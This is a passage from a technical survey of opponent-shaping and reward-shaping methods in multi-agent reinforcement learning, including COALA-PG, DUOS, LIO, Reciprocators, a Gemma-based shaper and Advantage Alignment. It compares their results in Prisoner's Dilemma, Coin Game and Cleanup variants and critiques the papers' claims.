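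They also tested CleanUp-lite, a simplified two-player Cleanup on a 5 × 4 grid with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. Dirt keeps appearing in the river. A new apple grows at every step when the river is clean, with probability two thirds when there is one patch of dirt, and never when there are three. An agent can also zap the other agent, which usually freezes it for five steps. Learning-aware agents trained with COALA-PG kept the river cleaner, zapped less, shared the cleaning more equally and earned more than agents trained with the other rules.

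The naive learners in this mixed pool began each meta-episode as copies of the learning-aware agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken too many games. They then had only five games to learn. The experiment shows that the training method works in a game where cooperating takes many actions, but the co-players were already competent at the start.

The mixed-pool result for trained networks also lacks an independent replication. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG, for which no code was available, and reproduced its success in shaping naive learners but not cooperation in the mixed pool. There they recovered about 4% of the published effect on their scale, which counted at least half as a success. Some undocumented detail may explain the failure. The failure doesn't affect the results with exact gradients, but it makes the trained agents weaker evidence than they first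 appear.

### Cooperation without naive learners or meta-episodes

COALA-PG divides agents into naive ones that learn fast and learning-aware ones that learn slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found this division unnecessary. Their group overlaps with the one behind COALA-PG, so the work is a follow-up, not an independent check.

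Every learning agent in the experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each game lasted 100 rounds. The agents had memory of the whole game but were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

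Some of the random strategies cooperate whatever happens, so the best reply is to defect. Others reciprocate strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Among random co-players that look only at the agent's last move, about one in seven would pass the 48-point threshold for the running example. An agent therefore earns more if it identifies its co-player's strategy in the first few rounds and adapts. It does this using its memory, without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

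This adaptation within a game replaces the naive learner's updates between games. If an agent adapts to whatever seems rewarding, a co-player can extort it by making cooperation rewarding. Each agent therefore learns quickly within a game, which lets others shape it, and slowly across games, where it learns ways to shape others through parameter updates.

Weis and colleagues tested the steps one at a time:

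- An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to find the best reply to a new one within a single game.
- They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
- They then trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

With the full mixture, agents learned to cooperate under both learning algorithms tested. One was a standard policy-gradient method. The other trained a network to predict how games unfold, and the agent favoured actions that led to high rewards in the predicted games.

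Two changes each led to mutual defection. When agents trained only against each other, they had no reason to learn to adapt. They also defected when they were told who their co-player was, even though the pool was still mixed. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can develop a separate policy for that case and doesn't need to infer anything from the co-player's behaviour.

For the prediction-based method, the first of these comparisons changes two things at once, because removing the random strategies also removed its initial training on games between them. The fixed length of 100 rounds also calls for caution, since a known last round gives agents that fully understand the game a reason to defect throughout. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but this may not hold for more capable networks.

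### DUOS: learning the update rule itself

In COALA-PG and Shaper, one network both plays the game and adapts to the co-player. Lee and colleagues split these jobs between two networks in Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS). A small network holds the agent's current policy, which starts out random against each new co-player. A second network, the update rule, changes that policy after every match of 20 rounds. The update rule is itself learned during training.

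The rule receives the agent's own payoff table and, for each possible outcome of the previous round, how often that outcome occurred, how often the co-player then cooperated, and the agent's own probability of cooperating and average reward. From these it calculates how much to raise or lower each of the agent's probabilities of cooperating. After training, the rule does not use the co-player's policy, parameters, rewards or learning rule. Training uses more information because the program calculates the exact value of each pair of policies.

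Training maximises the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches. The initial mix of co-players was 40% self-play, 40% naive learners, 10% agents that almost always cooperate and 10% that almost always defect. In a second stage, Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new agents to exploit the rule and added them to the mix. This made the rule clearly harder to exploit in Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, but the improvement in the Prisoner's Dilemma was small and uncertain.

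Against a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS cooperated in only 16% of rounds by the end, while the naive learner cooperated in 93%. In replays of these lifetimes with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner ended up cooperating in 14% of rounds. DUOS must therefore have produced the naive learner's cooperation by changing its own policy as the other agent learned.

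In a tournament of nine methods, DUOS earned the most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 2.18 per round, although it earned less than its co-player in six of eight pairings. A version of LOLA with opponent modelling came second at 1.96. DUOS earned 3.96 per round against the naive learner, which raised its average considerably, but it would still be first without the naive learner, at 1.93 against 1.83 for LOLA.

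DUOS also had the best average over five games, although it finished first only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It came second in Matching Pennies, third in Chicken and fifth in the Stag Hunt, where it used the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also came third in the Coin Game, but it had learned no shaping there. Its rule could only rescale an ordinary policy-gradient step and left that step almost unchanged.

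Two copies of DUOS earned 2.93 each per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but different methods rarely cooperated with each other. DUOS's best result with another learning-aware method was 2.58, against LOLA, which earned 2.76. M-FOS and Shaper earned only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, not much better than mutual defection in the running example.

### How selfish is the objective?

M-FOS, Shaper, COALA-PG and Weis and colleagues' agents train on their own reward alone. In self-play during training, DUOS instead credits each copy with the average of the two copies' values. This is Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial reward with a = 0.5, which is enough to make cooperation dominant in the running example.

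Lee and colleagues point out that in a version of DUOS trained only in self-play, both copies use the same rule and the games are symmetric. The average of the two copies' rewards is therefore also what either copy can expect to earn. Someone who wants a single rule that does well for its owner when it meets itself would maximise this average.

That defence is correct, but the objective differs from the one that creates the dilemma. If two agents in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma must use the same probability of cooperating p, each expects 1 + 3p − p². This increases up to p = 1, so the best shared policy is always to cooperate, even without repetition, reciprocity or any influence on learning. Cooperation between copies of DUOS is therefore weak evidence that selfish agents learn to cooperate by shaping each other. Its behaviour towards naive learners is better evidence of shaping, because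 DUOS is then credited only with its own return.

Khan and colleagues object to reward shaping because it "blurs the line between the problem setting" and the method. The same objection applies to this part of DUOS's training. The M-FOS agents that trained first on naive learners and then on each other cooperated almost fully with separate, selfish rewards, so the shared credit may not be necessary. But those agents had access to each other's policies, which DUOS does not have.

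### What happens to the naive learners

An obvious objection to all these methods is that they teach agents to exploit weaker learners, but whether the weaker learner loses depends on the game and the shaping method. The table gives Khan and colleagues' results per round for the Prisoner's Dilemma and per game for the others. They trained M-FOS with evolution strategies in the two grid games.

| Game | Shaping agent | Its reward | Naive co-player's reward | Rewards of two naive learners |
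|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0, −2.0 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | −2.0, −2.0 |
| Coin Game | Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47, 0.26 |
| Coin Game | M-FOS | 3.13 | 2.27 | 0.47, 0.26 |
| IPD in the Matrix | Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56, 5.56 |
| IPD in the Matrix | M-FOS | 15.49 | 23.88 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner would have been better off with another naive learner, even though both would have defected. In IPD in the Matrix, it earned about four times as much with a shaping agent. Shaper collected most of the coins early on, especially the "defect" coins, which left its co-player with mainly "cooperate" coins, and the co-player learned that cooperating was rewarded. In the Coin Game, the naive learner gained from M-FOS but lost heavily to Shaper. After long training, some agents in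 that game could also take every coin before a new co-player reached any, a cruder advantage than shaping that stopped the co-player from learning. Khan and colleagues changed what the agents observed to reduce this problem.

The tournament run by Lee and colleagues has a similar spread. The naive learner earned 0.90 per round against DUOS, its lowest score against any method and less than the 1.15 it would have earned against a fixed copy of DUOS's final policy. Against LOLA it earned 2.60, close to LOLA's 2.90. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners did more of the cleaning than their COALA-PG co-players but earned more than when paired with agents trained by the other rules. Meulemans and colleagues do not compare these earnings with what two naive learners earn together, so it is unclear whether being shaped made the naive learners better off.

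COALA-PG's training has to include exploitation, because the chance to exploit naive learners draws agents away from mutual defection. The exploitation harms nobody during training, since the naive learners are simulated and then discarded. But the trained agents still extort any naive learner they meet, and their selfish objective gives them no reason to stop.

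## Rewards built to influence how others learn: LIO, Reciprocators and a language-model shaper

A designer can also combine the two routes by changing a reward to influence what other agents learn. When such agents cooperate, the cause is often unclear. If the new reward by itself makes cooperation the better choice, the agents would cooperate even without influencing what others learn.

### Paying co-players to change

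In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents give rewards to one another. Their agent, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. The incentive function takes the agent's own observation and its co-players' current actions, and outputs a reward for each co-player between zero and a fixed maximum. The policy trains on the agent's extrinsic reward plus any rewards it receives from co-players.

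The incentive function has a different goal, and its training takes four steps:

1. The agents play a game and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase

own extrinsic return in the second game − α × payments made in the first game,

where α sets how much the payments count as a cost. For the last step, the program differentiates through the recipients' updates. It calculates how a slightly larger payment would have changed a recipient's policy, and how that change would have affected the payer's return.

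LOLA and LIO both differentiate through a co-player's update, but LOLA has to predict the update, while LIO uses the actual update after it happens. Yang and colleagues report that using the actual update makes the results better and less variable. LIO also separates an agent's influence on its co-player from its own actions in the game, so a LIO agent can reward cooperation and still defect, whereas a LOLA agent has to reciprocate to teach its co-player to cooperate.

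In the running example, a payment of m for each cooperative move changes the co-player's gradient from −(1 + p) to m − 1 − p. If the agent always defects, any payment above 1 makes the co-player learn to cooperate. If the agent pays 1.5, the co-player ends up with 1.5 points and the agent keeps 3.5 of its 5, the same unequal split as under a one-sided contract. Neither player needs to remember earlier rounds, because the payment rewards the cooperative move directly.

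An agent that looks only one update ahead may still choose not to pay. If both players cooperate half the time and the co-player's step size is 0.1, raising the payment by 1 raises the co-player's probability of cooperating by 0.1. This gains the agent 0.35 after the update, but the larger payment reduces its expected reward before the update by 0.5. The benefit would build up over later updates, which the agent ignores. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem in training when α was too large, and payments fell to zero before the agents had learned what payments could achieve.

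They therefore deducted nothing from the giver's reward for payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only a ten-thousandth of each payment's value in Cleanup. Willis and colleagues' question about where the extra reward comes from applies here too. These payments are not transfers, because the giver loses almost nothing. They work more like intrinsic rewards handed out by a co-player rather than the designer.

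### What the payments achieved

Escape Room is the clearest example of what payments can add. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 point for doing so. The best possible total is 9 points with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. The game ends when someone leaves, so the lever-pullers cannot recover their loss later.

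Over 20 runs, groups of LIO agents came close to the best total in both versions, while selfish policy-gradient agents had negative totals. Yang and colleagues also tested policy-gradient and LOLA agents that could make payments as an ordinary action. The policy-gradient agents sometimes solved the game, but results for both kinds of agent varied widely between runs. An ordinary learner maximises reward within one game, but the recipient's behaviour changes only after several updates, so the learner has trouble discovering that payments work.

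In Escape Room, the payments make a solution possible, and taking the recipient's learning into account makes it much easier to find. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the policy-gradient agents had the full cost of each payment deducted from their reward, while LIO's incentive function was trained on the full cost at only a tenth of the learning rate used for the benefits.

In a small two-player version of Cleanup, LIO agents collected far more apples than agents that made payments as an ordinary action or agents with Hughes and colleagues' guilt penalty. They collected nearly as many as a pair trained centrally to maximise total reward. One agent cleaned, while the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. In extrinsic reward, this split is as unequal as the outcomes that prosocial rewards often produce in Cleanup. The payments would make up for the difference only if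 the cleaner could use them for something outside training.

The rewards that the harvesting agent gave its partner also became less accurate. When Yang and colleagues tested it with scripted partners, it at first gave much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing. A co-player that learned this could have collected rewards without cleaning anything.

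In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents came close to full cooperation, about as close as LOLA agents, which don't make payments. Yang and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of LIO always reaches mutual cooperation. Their proof leaves out the cost of payments, so each agent always gains by offering more for cooperation. The proof therefore doesn't cover agents who bear that cost.

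The outcome was different when only one player could reward the other. The LIO agent rewarded a naive learner for cooperating and defected itself. Their combined extrinsic reward was close to −3 per round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection. Nearly all of that loss fell on the naive learner, whose extrinsic reward was lower than under mutual defection. LIO's recipients cannot refuse a reward, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using rewards to exploit others.

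All of this requires a way for one agent to add to another's reward. Some settings, such as markets, have one, but the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup do not, so the researchers had to add it.

### Reciprocators keep score

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators, which reward and punish co-players through ordinary moves in the game instead of payments. Reciprocators use a standard policy-gradient method and add only an intrinsic reward for returning favours and harms.

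The intrinsic reward depends on *value influence*. The value influence of one agent's action on another agent is

the other agent's expected return given that action − its average expected return over all the actions the first agent might have taken.

The average weights each action by the first agent's probability of taking it, with everyone else's actions held fixed. Value influence is like an advantage, except that it measures how much better than average the first agent's action was for another agent.

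A Reciprocator keeps a running balance with its co-player:

new balance = old balance + co-player's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the co-player.

A positive balance means that the Reciprocator owes its co-player a favour, and a negative one means that it has a harm to repay. Its bonus for each action is

old balance × Reciprocator's influence on the co-player.

Suppose a Reciprocator plays the running example with a co-player, each cooperates half the time, and only the current round's payoffs count. In the first round, the Reciprocator cooperates and the co-player defects. The Reciprocator gets 0 instead of the 1.5 that the co-player's average behaviour would have given it, so the co-player's influence is −1.5. The co-player gets 5 instead of an average of 3, so the Reciprocator's influence is +2. There is no bonus yet because the balance started at zero, but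 the balance now falls to −3.5.

In the second round, the co-player cooperates. The table shows the Reciprocator's options.

| Reciprocator's move | Payoff | Influence on co-player | Bonus | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | +1.5 | −5.25 | −2.25 |
| Defect | 5 | −1.5 | +5.25 | 10.25 |

The Reciprocator does better by retaliating. The co-player's influence on it is then +2, which brings the balance to −3.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 0. If the roles in the first round had been reversed, the balance would have been +3.5. Cooperating in the second round would then have been worth 8.25 to the Reciprocator and defecting −0.25, so it would have cooperated.

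This resembles tit-for-tat, but the Reciprocator can apply it in games where no single move counts as cooperating. A co-player that learns from its returns finds that helpful actions lead to better treatment and harmful ones to worse. Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment multiplies similar quantities.

Because influence is measured relative to an agent's usual behaviour, predictable behaviour has none, and a co-player that always cooperates gets no credit for it. This led to a cycle when Zhou and colleagues trained a Reciprocator with a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The Reciprocator first taught the learner to cooperate. Once the learner's cooperation became predictable, the bonus faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. That harm created a debt, which drew the Reciprocator back to cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

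A co-player could also try to make bad behaviour look normal, so that it no longer counted as harm. Zhou and colleagues make this harder by estimating the averages from stored games as well as recent ones, so that the averages change slowly.

### Do Reciprocators steer others or play a different game?

The main evidence comes from the Coin Game. (Zhou and colleagues give the penalty for losing a coin as 2 points in one place and 1 in another, but only 2 fits their remark that indiscriminate collecting averages zero.) A naive learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to take a much larger share of its own coins than one paired with M-FOS, and both it and the Reciprocator had positive rewards. It still collected coins at close to the maximum rate, so its preference between coins had changed. The naive learner paired with M-FOS collected far fewer coins of any kind because M-FOS got to them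 first. Khan and colleagues had also found this problem.

Two Reciprocators soon learned to collect mainly their own coins, earning about 8 points per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 points for Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents with opponent modelling. Zhou and colleagues also report that Reciprocators cooperated almost fully with each other in a round-robin of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

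Zhou and colleagues raise the objection that when both players are Reciprocators, the bonus may have turned the social dilemma into a cooperative game. They reply that the bonus encourages agents to shape each other's behaviour, which can take the form of cooperation, but does not reward cooperation for its own sake.

The payoffs in the example partly support this reply. When the balance is zero, there is no bonus, so the round is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and defecting is better. When the balance is negative, the bonus makes defecting even more attractive. The balance must be above two thirds for cooperating to be better whatever the co-player does. A prosocial agent with a large enough weight on its co-player's reward would cooperate in all these cases.

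But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Selfish learners struggle in the repeated game because they have to discover reciprocity, whereas the bonus directly rewards Reciprocators for reciprocating. Cooperation between two Reciprocators shows that agents designed to reciprocate can cooperate with each other, but it isn't evidence that agents pursuing only extrinsic reward would learn to do so.

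The experiment with a naive learner is more convincing because only the Reciprocator has the bonus. The naive learner's reward is unchanged, so it must have changed its behaviour because of how the Reciprocator played. However, Zhou and colleagues did not pair a naive learner with an ordinary prosocial agent, so we can't tell how much the running balance contributes. The balance probably matters a good deal, because a prosocial agent that cooperated unconditionally would give the naive learner no reason to leave that agent's coins alone.

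A Reciprocator's behaviour therefore comes from reward shaping, but it achieves cooperation with a naive learner by influencing what that learner learns. Even a selfish owner might have reason to use one, since two naive learners would average about zero reward in the Coin Game. However, the owner would have to choose the weight of the bonus by hand. Zhou and colleagues set it to 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in the Coin Game, and acknowledge that a poor choice could sacrifice too much reward for influence, or the reverse.

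### One language model with two objectives

Changing the objective and the learning rule independently separates the two causes more cleanly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* comes close to this with ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Both players are copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and choose each move by producing a single letter.

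Each meta-episode consists of five games of 20 rounds. The naive learner's prompt contains only the rules and the previous round's moves. The shaper's prompt also includes a count of each outcome so far in the meta-episode, which replaces the Shaper method's memory of earlier games.

The researchers used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of 4. In a second version, they raised only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6, and left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged. The table shows the average rewards per round after training, with the shaper's reward first when there is a shaper.

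| | True payoffs | First player gets 6 for mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96, 0.10 | 5.88, 2.86 |

With the true payoffs, the shaper defected while getting its co-player to cooperate almost all the time. The co-player could have guaranteed itself a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting, so the shaper had led it to a policy that was far from a best reply. With the altered payoffs, all runs reached mutual cooperation.

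Neither change was enough to produce mutual cooperation by itself. The altered payoff removes the first player's greed, because cooperating with a cooperator now gives it 6 and defecting gives it 4. The player's fear remains, because against a defector it still gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The second player has the original payoffs and still gains by defecting. With these payoffs, two naive learners end up in mutual defection because neither tries to change what the other learns.

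The same learning rule produced almost complete exploitation under one objective and cooperation under another. The rule lets the shaper move its co-player away from defection, and the shaper's objective determines where the co-player ends up. This is strong evidence against treating opponent shaping as a method of cooperation in its own right.

The Stag Hunt supports this interpretation. In the version tested, hunting stag together gives 4 each, the best outcome for both players. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, because 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare. A shaper and a naive learner averaged 3.96 each, with no change to either player's payoffs. Shaping was enough because the shaper's selfish objective already favoured hunting stag together.

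Several further tests make it less likely that the exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma resulted only from the particular set-up. A naive learner that received counts of past outcomes within each game still ended up in mutual defection, so the extra information alone does not explain the shaper's success. Shapers earned average rewards between 3.95 and 3.99 against co-players with different initial levels of cooperation. When the researchers presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average fell to 3.50 and its co-player's rose to 0.53, but the shaper still earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation.

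The altered objective reduces what the shaper earns in the original game. The 5.88 includes the doubled payoff for mutual cooperation. Without the doubling, the shaper would have earned only about 3 per round, compared with 3.96 when it exploited its co-player. An owner who cared only about the shaper's payoff in the original game would choose exploitation, but the altered objective raises the two players' combined payoff from about 4.1 to 5.9, so a designer who cared about both would prefer it.

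How a designer alters the objective also matters. The researchers considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but found that this moved the Nash equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects. If the shaper adds c times its co-player's payoff to its own, it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its co-player when 3 + 3c is greater than 4, which means c is above one third. But above the same threshold it also prefers being exploited to mutual defection, because 4c is then greater than 1 + c.

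So with these payoffs, any weight that removes greed also removes the single-round reason to defect against a defector. Raising only the payoff for mutual cooperation avoids this. The shaper then gets more reward from cooperating with a cooperator than from defecting, but still has an immediate reason to punish defection.

The results come from one small model playing games with two possible moves, with five training runs for each shaping experiment. The researchers tested only one altered payoff, which was well above the 4 points the shaper could get by exploiting its co-player, so the results don't show how small a change would have been enough. They also don't show whether models that could talk to each other would behave the same way.

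### Learning how much to care

Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, let each agent learn the weight instead of having a designer choose it. An agent maximises

own reward + c × co-player's reward,

and adjusts c during training. A positive c is prosocial, and a negative one makes the agent want its co-player to do badly. The policies update by SOS, Letcher and colleagues' more stable version of LOLA, using these weighted rewards.

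To adjust its weight c, each agent estimates from recent changes how much its co-player's weight tends to move when its own does. It then changes its weight in the direction that should improve its weighted reward, assuming the co-player will respond as before. Becoming more generous can therefore be worthwhile if the co-player tends to become more generous in return. Unlike LIO's incentive function, this calculation is not purely selfish, because the weighted reward includes the co-player's reward.

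In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents learned weights of 0.61 and 0.65 and cooperated fully, but LOLA and SOS also reached full cooperation in these experiments without such weights. With the payoffs Qiao and colleagues used, a weight above 0.5 makes cooperation the better choice even in a single round, so once the agents had learned their weights, they could cooperate without reciprocity or influence over each other's learning.

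The objection to pairs of Reciprocators applies more strongly here. Qiao and colleagues prove that if the product of the two weights is 1, the agents' objectives are the same apart from scale, so the task is purely shared. This happened in the tandem game, where both weights reached about 1 and each cyclist's loss fell to about −0.25, compared with an average of 0 for naive learners.

The learned weights made the most difference in the Stag Hunt, where agents with weights above 9 earned nearly 4 each by hunting stag, while LOLA and SOS agents averaged 0.90. But agents with both weights fixed at 1 earned 3.89, so most of the improvement came from including the co-player's reward and little from learning how much weight to give it. The main benefit of learning the weight is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance whether agents should cooperate in a game. In Matching Pennies, a game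 of pure conflict, the weights settled at about −0.04.

The method needs access to the co-player's rewards and gradients, and it did less well against co-players with no weight to adjust. A LOLA agent exploited it in the tandem game. In the Stag Hunt, it became hostile towards LOLA and SOS agents and ended up hunting hare. Qiao and colleagues attribute these failures to the co-players' constant preferences. The method's estimation rule may make the problem worse. When the recorded changes in either agent's weight are very small, the rule treats the co-player as matching every change one for one. It would therefore treat a selfish co-player whose weight is always zero as perfectly reciprocal.

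## Summed rewards against Advantage Alignment in the same games

A prosocial agent usually gives its co-player's reward a fixed weight, however the co-player behaves. In Duque and colleagues' method, Advantage Alignment, the weight depends on how well the agent itself has done so far. The two rules look similar, and researchers have trained agents with both in several of the same games, so they allow the most direct comparison of the two routes.

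### From two assumptions to a learning rule

Duque and colleagues assume that the co-player learns to maximise its own return, and that it favours actions that lead to higher returns. Specifically, its probability of taking action b in state s is proportional to

exp(β × Q²(s, b)),

where Q²(s, b), the action's Q-value, is the return the co-player can expect after taking it, and β sets how strongly the co-player prefers better actions. With β = 1 and two actions with Q-values of 3 and 2, it chooses the better one 73% of the time. If the agent's behaviour raises the higher Q-value to 4, this increases to 88%.

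The agent can therefore influence its co-player by changing how it responds to each action. The derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose that at time k the agent's advantage was A¹ₖ. If this was positive, the agent would gain by making the co-player's action at that time more likely. If it was negative, the agent would gain by making the action less likely.
2. The logarithm of the action's probability is β times its Q-value, minus a term that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Duque and colleagues ignore that term, so the agent makes an action more likely simply by raising its Q-value.
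3. The Q-value depends on what the agent does afterwards. The agent raises it by favouring later actions that have a positive advantage A²ₜ for the co-player.

Each of the agent's actions comes after many earlier moments. Adding up their effects gives the action at time t the credit

A¹ₜ + βγ × (Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ,

where the sum runs over all earlier times k. The first part is the ordinary selfish policy gradient. The second is the alignment term, which has four cases:

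| | Action helps the co-player | Action harms the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has done well so far | More likely | Less likely |
| Agent has done badly so far | Less likely | More likely |

Unlike LOLA, the rule does not require the agent to differentiate through a co-player's update. It changes only the number that multiplies each step of a standard policy-gradient method, so it takes little more computation than selfish training. In practice, researchers tune β for each game because they don't know how strongly a real co-player prefers better actions.

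An earlier method from the same group, Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA), makes the same assumption about the co-player's probabilities. Duque and colleagues show that its rule differs from Advantage Alignment's only in multiplying each past advantage by 1 minus the probability of the action the co-player took. If the co-player was 90% likely to cooperate anyway, its cooperation gets a tenth of the weight, which makes sense because the agent can't make it much more likely. Advantage Alignment drops this factor, so it can handle continuous actions, such as the size of a bid, for which LOQA would need an intractable integral.

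Duque and colleagues also argue that LOLA multiplies the two players' advantages in a similar way, under a restrictive condition on the policies' parameters. Their proof omits some products when it multiplies two sums, so the exact formula is doubtful, but the general resemblance remains.

### A constant weight and a conditional one

Training on the sum of both players' rewards is the same as using a prosocial reward with a = 0.5, apart from a factor of two. It credits an action with A¹ₜ + A²ₜ, so the co-player's advantage always has a weight of 1.

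Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 4 for its co-player, as a generous move might. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and suppose there was one earlier round, in which the agent's advantage was either +2 or −2. The weight on the co-player's advantage is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 in the first case and −1.62 in the second.

| | Agent's past advantage was +2 | Agent's past advantage was −2 |
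|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Advantage Alignment | −1 + 1.62 × 4 = 5.48 | −1 − 1.62 × 4 = −7.48 |

Summed rewards make the generous move more likely whether or not the agent did well in the earlier round, while Advantage Alignment does so only if the agent did well.

In the running example, Advantage Alignment leads to something like tit-for-tat. If both players cooperate half the time and only the current round counts, the agent's advantage is 0.75 or 2.75 when its co-player cooperates, and −2.25 or −1.25 when its co-player defects. The weight is therefore positive if the co-player cooperated on its last move and negative if it defected. In the one-shot game, there are no past advantages, so the alignment term is zero and the agent learns to defect, while an agent trained on summed rewards would still cooperate.

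Like Advantage Alignment, a Reciprocator multiplies a record of past treatment by the agent's current effect on its co-player. But a Reciprocator adds the resulting bonus to its reward, and a policy gradient credits an action with all the reward that follows. In the earlier example, the 5.25-point bonus for retaliating therefore also counts in favour of the cooperative move that the co-player had just exploited. Advantage Alignment gives its extra credit only to the current action. A Reciprocator also subtracts the favours it has already done from its record, so after one round of mutual cooperation in the example, its balance is zero, while the Advantage Alignment weight is still positive.

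### Which equilibria does it preserve?

Duque and colleagues claim that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, meaning that it does not push agents away from an equilibrium they are already playing. Their proof starts from the fact that every action a player uses at an equilibrium must be a best reply. These actions therefore all have the same Q-value and an advantage of zero. The alignment term multiplies advantages, so it is also zero.

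This argument works for pure equilibria, such as permanent mutual defection or two tit-for-tat players, in which each player always takes the same action in a given situation. It does not work in general for mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random. This is because the proof uses the advantage of a player's own action, averaged over what the co-player might do, while the learning rule uses the advantage of the two actions that occurred, which is usually not zero when the co-player's move is random.

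This problem arises in the earlier game of Chicken, where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3.5 for defecting on a cooperator and 1.5 for cooperating with a defector. If both cooperate with probability 0.5 in every round, each averages 2.25 and neither can do better by changing only its own policy. But an agent's advantage is 0.75 or 1.25 when its co-player cooperates, depending on its own action, and −0.75 or −1.25 when its co-player defects. An agent that can remember the last round will learn to cooperate more after its co-player cooperates and less after it defects, and so leave the equilibrium.

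Even for pure equilibria, the theorem gives no reason to expect good ones rather than bad ones. It also doesn't prove that agents starting near an equilibrium will move towards it. If it did, agents starting close to mutual defection would move towards mutual defection.

### Results with small networks

In a 16-round repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents with memory of the whole game learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues then tested their agents against other policies in their version of the Coin Game.

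In the version of the paper submitted for review, Duque and colleagues report an average reward of 0.28 for each of two Advantage Alignment agents. Two agents that always cooperated got 0.35 each, and two that always defected got 0. Against a constant defector, Advantage Alignment agents got −0.08 and the defector got 0.15, less than the 0.31 it would have earned by always cooperating with them. An agent that always cooperated got −0.27 against the defector, which got 0.63. LOQA agents did about as well as Advantage Alignment agents. None of the agents in this comparison trained on summed rewards.

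Duque and colleagues did include such agents in a negotiation game. In each round, two agents simultaneously bid between 0 and 5 for each item, and each item is worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. An agent that bids p against a co-player's bid of o receives

p × value / max(5, p + o).

If both agents bid 5 for everything, they split every item and average 1.5 points per item. If each bids only for the items it values more, they average 2.5. The results below are these rewards divided by 5, so the two outcomes score 0.30 and 0.50.

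In the original negotiation game, each agent knows only its own values. Duque and colleagues made the values public because Advantage Alignment uses the co-player's value function during training, which would otherwise have given it an unfair advantage over selfish agents. The selfish agents used Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The table shows the average reward of the agent named in each row.

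| | Against selfish PPO | Against summed-reward PPO | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish PPO | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Summed-reward PPO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Advantage Alignment | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Duque and colleagues' claim that Advantage Alignment solves this dilemma seems too strong. Its agents got 0.35 with each other, only a quarter of the way from 0.30 to 0.50 and slightly less than agents trained on summed rewards. The methods differ more clearly in how much a selfish agent gains by being greedy. It got 0.40 against a summed-reward agent, more than the 0.36 that two summed-reward agents got with each other. Against an Advantage Alignment agent it got 0.34, so it no longer gained by being greedy. Training was also unstable, and Duque and colleagues used each agent from the point in training when its return was highest.

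The largest gap was in Commons Harvest, where seven agents share six patches of apples. In the test, five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. Scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and a greedy reference agent gets 1. The best of ten training runs scored 1.63 for Advantage Alignment, 0.94 for selfish PPO and 0.39 for summed-reward PPO.

Reciprocity contributed less to this result than it might seem. The best agents each guarded a patch, zapped anyone who approached, and ate with moderate restraint. With β twice as large, agents instead moved among the patches and left some apples on each. Total reward was highest when all agents behaved this way, but greedy agents exploited them.

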